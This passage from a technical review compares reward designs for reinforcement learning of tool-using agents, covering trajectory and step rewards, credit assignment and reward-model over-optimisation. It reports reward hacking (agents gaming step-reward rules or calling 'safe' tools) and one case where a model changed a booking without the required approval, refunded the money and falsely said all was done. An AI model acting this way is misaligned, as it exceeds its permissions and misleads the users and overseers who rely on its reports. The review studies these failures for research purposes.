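Adding SWE-RM to the tests raised scores on these benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.5 points. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests, even though it never runs the code. But the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice between a model and the tests. Replacing SWE-RM with a model that selected attempts equally well but had a lower AUC and worse calibration lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. Shum and colleagues did not combine that weaker model with the tests, so it is unclear how much of the drop the tests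 would have prevented.

SWE-RM learned from far more data than AutoTraj's reward model, and its gain may depend on flaws in the tests. A model trained on many thousands of test results can learn what a working fix usually looks like and partly reward a good fix that a faulty test rejected. When the answer check is nearly perfect, a trajectory score has fewer such errors to correct.

### What the training curves show

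The claim that AutoTraj trains more stably is based on two plots of validation reward. The reward rises steadily with the trajectory score, but fluctuates widely and improves more slowly without it.

This would be good evidence if both plots show the same quantity, but Gong and colleagues do not say whether they do. If each plot shows the reward used in that run, only the first includes the trajectory bonus. The first curve could then rise more steadily even if answer accuracy fluctuates equally in both runs, because the bonus might rise smoothly, perhaps as the policy learns to avoid words like "maybe". The same fluctuations would also look smaller on a plot whose vertical axis covers a wider range. Plotting answer accuracy for both runs on the same axes would rule out both explanations.

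SWE-RM's curves are better evidence because Shum and colleagues plot success on SWE-bench Verified for all four rewards. With tests alone, the agent improved slowly at first and levelled off early. With SWE-RM alone, it improved quickly at first but did less well later, probably because the policy had begun to learn from the model's errors. The combined reward gave the fastest and smoothest improvement. This supports the claim that progress is smoother, at least with a reward model as good as SWE-RM.

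Smoothness also depends on how a team draws its curves. In its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) plots accuracy on mathematics and programming tests as an average over three adjacent checkpoints. If the noise at each checkpoint is independent, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation by about 42%. The practice is reasonable, but two curves are comparable only if both teams smooth them the same way.

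How smoothly accuracy rises in one run doesn't show how much final accuracy varies between seeds. Five runs can each rise smoothly and still end far apart. For a developer who can train only once, that variation matters more than fluctuations during training.

The share of groups without signal is the easiest of the four measures to record, because the training code already computes every group's standard deviation. Recording it would also test Gong and colleagues' explanation directly. If most of AutoTraj's groups without signal contain only wrong answers, its gated score can't have helped by giving them signal.

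Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, measured something close to this for agents that do office tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward and four attempts per task, a 122-billion-parameter model earned some reward on 16.8% of the training tasks, and a 35-billion-parameter model on only 2.4%. When the reward became the fraction of grading criteria that an attempt met, the larger model earned some reward on 82.7% of the tasks. The 82.7% figure slightly overstates the usable signal, since four attempts that meet the same number of criteria still tie. The large improvement came from partial credit, without a learned trajectory score.

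### Shorter trajectories

AutoTraj's clearest result is that the agent with the trajectory score writes shorter attempts, averaging 251 tokens while the answer-only agent averages 531. On GSM8K, it averages 158 tokens compared with 496, with about the same accuracy. Counting only correct attempts, it averages 165 tokens over all benchmarks, compared with 486. GSM8K alone has 1,319 problems, so chance can't explain a difference this large between the two agents.

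It is less clear that the trajectory score shortened the agent's attempts, because the paper gives no length for the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. That model had imitated short trajectories, 45% of them by AutoTIR, whose attempts average 236 tokens. Answer-only training may therefore have made attempts longer, while the trajectory score merely prevented this. AutoTraj's version of GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a long wrong attempt is penalized less per token than a short one, which can make wrong attempts longer.

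Either way, shorter trajectories are useful because they take less compute to generate. But a simple bonus for correct answers with short trajectories might achieve the same without 7,178 training pairs and a second 7-billion-parameter model.

Gong and colleagues also report that AutoTraj's correct trajectories have an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the answer-only agent. They measured quality with the same formula used to label the reward model's training pairs. Each agent made one attempt per question, so the length part of the formula was the same for all agents, and only the scores for doubt words and repetition could differ. If repetition was equal, the 0.10 gap means the share of trajectories without the listed doubt words was 25 percentage points higher for AutoTraj.

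This confirms that the reward model learned something like the formula and that the policy adapted to it. Testing whether the searches and calculations also improved requires a judge that is independent of the formula.

### The case for answer-only rewards

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards on R1's reasoning tasks in 2025, partly because it worried about reward hacking. It did use learned reward models for requests that no program can check, such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking. The same concern applies to tool-using agents when a program can check the result, because a learned score then adds errors that training rewards the agent for exploiting.

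Microsoft's ThinkingBox shows how thorough a check of the result can be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes it as a simulated workplace in which an agent talks to a user and changes records through tools. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotels and car insurance. After each attempt, a program inspects the database, accepting any route to the right final state and rejecting wrong, missing or extra changes. For some tasks, the program also checks the agent's final reply.

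In one task, a traveler wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that in 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the money and told the traveler that everything was done.

Microsoft then used the check as a reward of 1 or 0. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* adds that technical breakdowns are recorded separately, so they never count as the agent's failures. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the release, the team ran the original model several times on candidate training tasks and kept 187 that it solved in some runs but not others. The team trained the model on these tasks with GRPO for 50 steps, then tested it 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks.

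| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.70%) | 6,163 (60.78%) |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

In the hotel task, the trained model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts and got every record right in 19.

The second row measures a strict kind of stability, in the finished agent rather than in training. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of solving a task 20 times in a row, while one that succeeds 97% of the time has a 54% chance. In just 50 steps, a pass-or-fail reward evidently taught the model to do reliably what it could already do sometimes, without any judgment of the trajectory. Choosing the tasks carefully had dealt with much of the problem of empty groups before training began.

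The drop of seven tasks in the third row may point to a drawback of the training. According to PyTorchKR, the team's interpretation is that training shifted the model's probability toward routes that work repeatedly and away from rarer ones. The drop is also small enough to be chance, since a task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never being solved in 20 attempts. A trajectory score that favors one style among correct rollouts could narrow the range of routes further, so tests of such scores should also count the tasks solved at least once.

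ThinkingBox has no run with a trajectory score, so it can't show that such a score would add nothing. Its result also comes from only one model, and outsiders can't repeat the training because the 187 tasks are not public. Microsoft's blog post describes the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, but the instructions published with the code describe new tasks from the same domains. If the instructions are right, the gain is less surprising.

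*One Success Isn't Reliability* raises a more direct objection to scoring trajectories. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so the agent's replies and tool calls were poor indicators of whether it had completed the task. When the conversation is polite and the calls succeed, a reward model that reads the trajectory may miss a record that the agent never updated, but the program that checks the database will detect the omission.

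A developer can also improve the answer check instead of adding a second reward. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, trained a model to turn questions into database queries. The usual reward compares the rows a query returns with the correct rows. But two queries with different meanings can return the same rows from one database, and this reward also ignores whether the model used the background knowledge supplied with the question. The team had experts verify the training data and changed the reward to address these faults. The resulting model exceeded the human score of 92.96% on BIRD, a standard benchmark. When lucky answers have a few known causes, removing those causes is safer than relying on a general reward model to detect them.

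These methods require a result that a program can check in detail, such as a database of bookings or an answer like "42". Research reports and long investigations often don't produce one, and the alternative to a learned score is then usually another model's opinion of the output.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The comparisons so far mostly measure accuracy, which answer-only training rewards directly. A trajectory score could leave accuracy unchanged and still be worthwhile if more of the right answers came from sound reasoning.

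Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which used GSM8K to compare models trained on final answers with models trained on the steps of a solution. Both had similar rates of wrong answers, and supervising only the answers needed fewer labels. But correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best system cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier method. Counting only right answers would have hidden most of the difference between the two kinds of training.

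The models in that work used no tools, but the lesson should carry over. An agent can guess a year correctly without looking it up, but the difference matters when a person relies on the cited source. To measure that difference, judges need to inspect the trajectories. AutoTraj's quality score doesn't meet this need, and Fan and colleagues evaluate only final answers.

### A fair test

To isolate the effect of the trajectory score, every run should start from the same fine-tuned policy and use the same queries. Five versions of the reward would cover the main alternative explanations. The bonus goes only to rollouts that pass AutoTraj's gate.

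| Version | Bonus | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | None | The ordinary baseline |
| Answer-only with more rollouts | None | Extra computation would have helped as much |
| Trajectory score | The reward model's scores | The scores contain useful judgments |
| Shuffled scores | The same scores, randomly reassigned within the group | Any variation in reward would have helped |
| Length only | The same scores, with the highest going to the shortest rollout | The reward model mainly rewards brevity |

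For example, suppose four correct rollouts have trajectory scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 and lengths of 300, 180, 450 and 220 tokens. The length-only version would give them 0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and a shuffled version might give them 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. All three versions use the same four numbers, so the rewards have the same mean and standard deviation and differ only in which rollout gets which number.

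The shuffled version is needed because even random rewards can improve some models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with purely random rewards raised a Qwen2.5 mathematics model's score on MATH500 by about 21 points, while models from other families gained little. AutoTraj also uses a Qwen2.5 model, so part of its gain could have a similar cause.

An equal-computation comparison should count all the computation that the trajectory score requires. AutoTraj's reward model reads each rollout once, which takes little computation compared with generating the rollout. Agent-RRM writes an analysis of every trajectory, which can take nearly as much computation as another rollout. The answer-only version with more rollouts should get the same total, including the computation used to train the reward model. It should also get an equally thorough learning-rate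 search, because a poorly tuned baseline is the most obvious weakness in AutoTraj's comparison.

Smaller gains take more seeds to confirm. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five seeds per version give a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points on the difference between versions. That is small enough to confirm a gain like AutoTraj's 4.08 points, but confirming its average gain of 0.84 points outside the contest sets would take about 25 seeds per version. Small test sets also add noise. Averaging 32 attempts at each AIME problem would remove most of the randomness of a single attempt, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

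Each run should record answer accuracy at regular checkpoints, the share of groups that give no training signal, trajectory length and any collapse in training. Experts who don't know which reward trained which agent can then check a sample of trajectories with correct answers for unsupported claims, needless tool calls and lucky guesses.

If the trajectory score beats all four alternatives on accuracy or on the experts' ratings, the reward model is worth using. If it only matches the length-only version, the developer can drop the reward model and reward short correct answers directly. If it does no better than shuffled scores, the reward model contributed nothing measurable, even if the curve is smooth. If accuracy stays the same but the final results vary less between seeds, Gong and colleagues would be right about stability, and the score would be most useful to teams that can do only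 one run.

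## Choosing between one score per trajectory, scores per step and direct comparison

A trajectory score doesn't show which steps helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to put five towers in order of their opening years. Step 4 needlessly searches for the height of one tower, and the other nine steps are sound. All ten steps get the rollout's advantage, whether it is +1 or −1.

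Averaging over many rollouts eventually separates good steps from bad ones, but slowly. Suppose one kind of bad tool call lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 50%. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 here, so the difference of 0.1 reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 rollouts with the call and 200 without it. A reliable judgment of the step itself would reveal the fault in one rollout.

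### Asking a model about each step

The simplest way to get such judgments is to ask for them. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step, they ask whether it made progress toward completing the task. Their method, DM-PRM, adds the standardised answer to the usual advantage:

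$$A_{i,k} = A_i + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the probability for step $k$ of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all rollouts for the query, and $w$ is a weight.

Suppose each sound step in the tower example gets 0.8, the needless search gets 0.1, and the other rollouts have the same mix of scores. Then $\mu$ is 0.73 and $\sigma$ is 0.21. With $w = 1$, a sound step gains 0.33 and the search loses 3. If the rollout's advantage is +1, each sound step gets +1.33 and the search gets −2. If every rollout for the query fails, $A_i$ is 0, but the policy still learns from the step credits.

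This matters most early in training. In the first iteration, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, and in 14 of 16 groups in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Adding the step credit to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld, averaged over three training runs, and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. Scoring 128 rollouts costs about $0.12.

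A step reward can also lower an agent's success rate. When the team replaced Jev with a rule that rewarded any valid, unrepeated action that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't help complete the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM.

In WebShop, training on Jev's own scores made the agent browse more and buy less. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored below the average step and searching scored above it. The team fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as one purchase with another, but a developer has to define suitable kinds for each new environment.

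Jev's input also includes whether the rollout succeeded, so its step scores could partly repeat the outcome. In ALFWorld, the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, which suggests this effect was small there.

### Tracing a rubric's verdicts to steps

DM-PRM adds step credit to an outcome reward, but many tasks have no program that can check the outcome. For these tasks, *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as passed, failed or not applicable. The judge proposes criteria from the task description and then from each rollout, and merges them into one rubric for the whole group of rollouts. It drops any criterion that no rollout failed. A rollout's reward is the number of criteria passed minus the number failed, divided by the sum of the two. For example, a rollout that passes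 six criteria and fails two gets a reward of 0.5.

For every verdict, the judge also cites the steps responsible. The quality $Q_j$ of step $j$ is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. DRACO then redistributes the rollout's advantage $A$ over its steps:

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

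where step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$. The sum of the advantages over all tokens stays the same as in GRPO.

Suppose the ten steps in the tower example are equally long, the nine sound steps have quality 1 and the needless search has quality 0. If the rollout's advantage is +1, each sound step gets +1.11 and the search gets 0. If it is −1, the sound steps get 0 and the search gets −10. This is ideal when the judge is right, but one wrong citation can put the penalty for a whole rollout on a sound step. The rule also needs citations for good steps. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps, so if the judge cites only the search in a rollout with a negative advantage, all ten steps get −1 again.

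DRACO compares one score per trajectory with step-level credit fairly directly, because both methods used the same kind of rubric in training. The experiments used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by calling the interfaces of nine simulated apps.

| Reward | Ordinary test tasks | Harder test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Outcome checked by unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 |
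| Fixed rubric, one score | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| New rubric for each task, one score | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| New rubric for each task, step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 |

Step credit added 2 to 3 points when the judge wrote a new rubric for each task, but had no clear effect when the judge used a fixed rubric. A single rubric score did about as well as the unit tests. The judge was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter model that produced AutoTraj's scores. When the policy's base model served as the judge, the ordinary test result fell to 81.1.

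### Checking a suspect step by running it

Both methods turn a model's opinion of a step directly into reward. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge model only to choose which part of a rollout to test. Their method, ProVer, works in groups where some rollouts succeed but fewer than half do:

1. The judge compares one successful rollout with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four steps that may explain the difference.
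2. The software restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the policy completes the task eight times from there. It does the same from the state just after the segment.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the difference is added to the advantage of every token the policy wrote in the segment.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. ProVer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed from before the segment and six of eight from after it, the success rate rises by 0.5, so the steps in the segment get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

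With only eight continuations on each side, that difference of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. ProVer ignores negative differences, so chance alone will give some useless segments a bonus. It also never penalises a step. In the tower example, it might give extra credit to the search that found a hard date, but the needless search would keep the same positive advantage.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, ProVer averaged 64.4 over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions, compared with 60.1 for GRPO. GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts scored 59.8, and ProVer with randomly chosen segments scored about 59.7, so the gain seems to depend on the judge's choice of segment. On the search questions, which are the closest of the three to AutoTraj's tasks, the score rose from 40.9 to 47.0. The policy generated only 2% to 17% more tokens, but each update on the search questions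 took 62% longer. The method also requires an environment that software can rewind, which rules out live bookings and many websites.

An agent can itself supply the first guess about which steps deserve credit. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that summarise long histories and cite the earlier turns with the most important evidence. A cited turn in a successful rollout gets extra credit, which grows if other successful rollouts cite a similar turn and disappears if failed ones do. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, by 8.5 points over the best competing method. The extra credit multiplies the existing advantage, so it has no effect when every rollout fails.

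### Why SeekJudge averages its step scores

Steps are harder to judge than outcomes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic judges agreed with people less about the process than about the result, which it attributes to the process being more subjective. Ready-made step-level models also did little better than guessing on ToolPRMBench. When step scores are unreliable, it may be safer to combine them into one number.

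Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, take this middle course for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A 9-billion-parameter judge scores the whole trajectory and each of its $N$ steps, and the reward is

$$R = S^{\text{trajectory}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k^{\text{step}}$$

GRPO then gives every step of the rollout the same advantage, so step scores help rank rollouts but do not assign credit within them.

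Averaging the step scores avoids the length problem that T-REX had from summing rewards. If each step scored 0.5, adding ten harmless steps to a ten-step trajectory would double the sum but leave the average at 0.5. Averaging also reduces the effect of random errors in individual scores.

Averaging step scores dilutes a fault in a long trajectory. If sound steps score 1 and bad steps score 0, one bad call lowers the reward by 0.1 in a ten-step trajectory but only by 0.02 in a fifty-step one. The policy can also raise its average by adding easy steps that score well.

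On human-labeled trajectories, SeekJudge found only 33% of the faulty steps, and 44% of the steps it flagged were faulty. It still worked well as a reward. Across six combinations of model and task domain, agents trained with it had a success rate on test tasks 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the benchmark's own rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Agents trained with the rules did better on the training tasks, so SeekJudge's advantage was in generalization to new tasks.

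### Ranking the rollouts directly

A judge can also compare trajectories instead of scoring them one at a time. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that single scores become less useful as a policy improves, because the trajectories grow more alike and their scores fall in a narrow range, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In one case the paper examined, a judge's scores for the same trajectory varied about as much across repeated readings as the scores of different trajectories did. GRPO then amplifies this noise along with the real differences.

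ArenaRL's judge compares two rollouts at a time, including their reasoning and tool calls, and sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Comparing all pairs among 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons, so ArenaRL uses a tournament instead. The judge first compares 15 of the rollouts with a reference rollout, in which the policy always chose its most probable token. These results are used to seed a knockout tournament so that the strongest rollouts don't meet in the early rounds. The knockout takes another 15 comparisons. In a test with eight rollouts per group, the tournament gave an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% from comparing all pairs.

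The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards, so the advantages are the same whether the best rollout is much better than the worst or barely different from it. Ranking therefore doesn't prevent noise from being amplified. It helps only if direct comparisons are more accurate than single scores.

On travel-planning tasks, two judge models rated the ArenaRL agent's work above a reference solution in 41.8% of decided cases, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with single scores. The single scores covered only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also assessed the process, so the gap may not be due to ranking alone. One of the two judge models had also been the judge in training. The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from fitting that model's preferences.

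### Training on the pairs without a reward model

If a developer already has ranked pairs, direct preference optimization, or DPO, can train the policy on them without a reward model. It starts from the reward maximisation problem with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi$ for a reward $r$ then satisfies

$$r(q,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid q)} + C(q)$$

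The constant $C(q)$ cancels in the pairwise ranking loss, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid q)}\right)$$

The probability of each tool result given the call is the same under both policies, so it also cancels, and only the tokens that the policy writes affect the loss. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the better trajectory by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 3. The gap is then $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ and the loss is 0.37, the same as for two reward scores that differ by 0.8.

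DPO could train directly on AutoTraj's 7,178 pairs without new rollouts, but it would push the policy toward the style of the larger model, which wrote every better trajectory. The pairs also stay fixed while the policy changes. In addition, the loss falls even if the better trajectory becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the worse one drops further.

**iStar: step rewards from the same loss.** Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid fixed pairs by making new ones from the policy's successful and failed rollouts during training. They use the DPO loss to train a second language model, with the policy's previous version as the reference. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so the implied reward splits into one part per step:

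$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{second}}(a_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k)}$$

where $a_k$ is the text that the policy wrote at step $k$, and both probabilities depend on everything before it. If the second model is 1.5 times as likely as the old policy to write a step, the step's reward is $0.41\beta$. If it is a quarter as likely, the reward is $-1.39\beta$. iStar standardises these rewards across the group and adds them to the ordinary advantage.

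In WebShop, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%, averaged over three seeds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists as an advantage that iStar needs no explicit reward model and no reruns of the environment, though it still has to train the second language model. iStar's main theoretical weakness, which T-REX's summed rewards share, is that the pairs constrain only the total for each trajectory, so the division among steps depends on how the second model generalises. If the needless tower search occurs equally often in successes and failures, the pairs provide no evidence that it is bad.

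### Rewards computed from execution

When tools have strict interfaces, a program can give partial credit without a learned judge. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, give each rollout up to 10 points, then scale the total to lie between 0 and 1:

- 1 point for output that the software can parse
- up to 3 points for valid tool names, parameters and data types
- 1 point if every call runs without an error
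- 5 points for the right answer

A rollout with a wrong answer gets 5 points if all its calls run and 3.75 if one missing parameter makes a call fail. A group with no right answers can therefore still produce an update, and any working sequence of calls can earn full credit.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 97.9% of tasks that needed two connected tool calls and 90% of those that needed six. The same model trained with rewards only for format and the right answer solved 1.25% and 0%. The gap is extreme because the untrained model solved none of these tasks without examples in its prompt, so answer-only training had almost nothing to reinforce. With three examples in its prompt, the untrained model solved 72% of the two-call tasks. A policy that starts from supervised fine-tuning, like AutoTraj's, would probably gain much less.

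Even simple checks can lead to reward hacking. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the check on names and parameters but still gave a point for successful execution, the model sent most queries to a few "safe" tools that always ran, and got the answers wrong.

A program can also check what the calls achieved. *WEFT* (2026) scores a trajectory by the share of checkpoints it passes, using changes in a database or workspace and tool results. Such checks are hard to write for open web searches. In the tower example, the search for a height uses a valid tool and returns a result, so TIER would give the rollout the maximum score.

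### Outcome labels in theory

It seems natural that labels for whole trajectories should require far more data than labels for steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the difference is modest. They take $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, each labeled only with its total reward, and fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals. For any policy $\pi$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in its estimated average reward is at most a constant times

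$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C$ measures coverage. $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ makes any combination of situation and action more common than it is in the data.

Importantly, $C$ concerns single steps. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten actions, the whole trajectory becomes 1,024 times as likely, but each action may be only twice as common. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from outcome labels would require data in proportion to the larger number. The bound still grows with trajectory length, so doubling the length requires eight times as many trajectories to keep the bound constant.

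The proof assumes that the trajectories are independent samples from one fixed policy, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that this reward is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current situation and action. The last assumption is awkward for tool-using agents because the value of a step often depends on earlier steps, so the "situation" has to include earlier text. But if it includes all the earlier text, the last situation and action make up the whole trajectory, and $C$ can still be as large as 1,024. The result is most encouraging when a compact record, such as the current state of a database, contains everything relevant.

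Jia and colleagues extend the result to ranked pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and to DPO. Their theorem is about how much information the labels contain, so it doesn't imply that GRPO with one score per rollout uses that information efficiently. They also prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much each action changes that policy's expected reward, can serve as an optimal step reward. ProVer's comparison before and after a segment estimates this advantage. Rewarding the chance of success after a step without subtracting the chance before it can lead to a worse policy, because it rewards steps taken from positions that were already easy.

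### Matching the method to the task

AutoTraj's training trajectories have at most three tool calls, so a single score per trajectory leaves little doubt about which call was at fault. Scoring each step is more useful when trajectories run to tens of steps. ProVer suits tasks with a reliable outcome check and an environment that software can restore, if the policy already succeeds sometimes. If the policy almost never succeeds, DM-PRM or execution checks can still provide a signal. DRACO and ArenaRL suit work such as research reports, where no program can check the result. DPO needs the least compute and suits developers who have good pairs but cannot run rollouts.

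| Method | Labels needed | Extra cost per rollout | If all rollouts fail | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory reward model | Ranked trajectory pairs | One reading by the reward model | Ranks the failures, unless a gate blocks the score | Same credit for every step |
| DM-PRM | Outcomes and one question per environment | About $0.001 | Step credit remains | Wrong comparisons can discourage necessary steps |
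| DRACO | None, but a strong judge | At least two judge calls | Rubric scores can still differ | One wrong citation can shift a large penalty |
| ProVer | Outcomes | 2–17% more generated tokens, plus under $0.001 for the judge | No step credit | Noisy estimates; needs a restorable environment; never penalises a step |
| iStar | Outcomes | Training and running a second model | No new pairs, but step rewards remain | Pairs do not determine the split among steps |
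| SeekJudge | A few human-labeled trajectories, expanded by larger models | Two short calls per step, plus up to eight rounds of questions | Scores can still differ | Long trajectories dilute faults; same credit for every step |
| ArenaRL | None, but a strong judge | About four judge calls with 16 rollouts | Ranks the failures | Full-sized updates even for nearly equal rollouts |
| DPO | Ranked trajectory pairs | No rollouts needed | Can learn from ranked failures | Fixed pairs go out of date; copies style |
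| TIER | Right answers and tool specifications | Almost none | Partial credit remains | Cannot detect a pointless call that runs |

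## Running the training and detecting exploitation of the reward model

AutoTraj trains its reward model once, before reinforcement learning starts, and uses it until the run ends. The policy keeps changing, so scores that were accurate at the start can become misleading.

One cause is distribution shift, where the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. AutoTraj's pairs contain AutoTIR's attempts and a larger model's repairs. The first rollouts resemble these because the policy has just learned to imitate such trajectories, but after a few hundred updates it may write text unlike anything in the pairs. Gong and colleagues suggest using their reward model to train other tool-using models too, where the mismatch would exist from the first step.

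Training also magnifies the reward model's errors. If 1% of rollouts contain a quirk that the reward model scores far too high, its accuracy on held-out pairs barely drops. But with 16 rollouts per query, about 15% of groups contain the quirk at least once, and the rollouts with the quirk tend to get the largest advantages in those groups. Training therefore makes the quirk more common, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced again. Quirks that score far too low become rarer, so the remaining errors mostly inflate the score.

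### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured exploitation of reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of chat replies. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked its score from the 6-billion-parameter model. The language model used no tools.

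They measured how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

The unit is the nat. At 2.3 nats, the policy is typically ten times as likely as the starting model to write its own outputs. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

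$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the initial improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ (7.4 nats). It falls back to zero at $d = 7.39$ (about 55 nats), although the learned score has continued to rise. The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

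Random noise alone cannot explain the decline. If the learned score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then a fixed fraction of every increase in score is real:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half the increase in score reflects a real improvement, so quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to extremely long answers that are worse.

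Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data were no better than one, while four times as much new data helped substantially. AutoTraj's 7,178 pairs are above the threshold of about 2,000, but that threshold comes from chat replies and may not apply to tool use.

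Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given query. They recommend letting $K$ grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. In the most favorable case, $p = 1$, this logarithm is 8.9 for AutoTraj's pairs and 11.2 for ten times as many. Ten times the data would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 12%.

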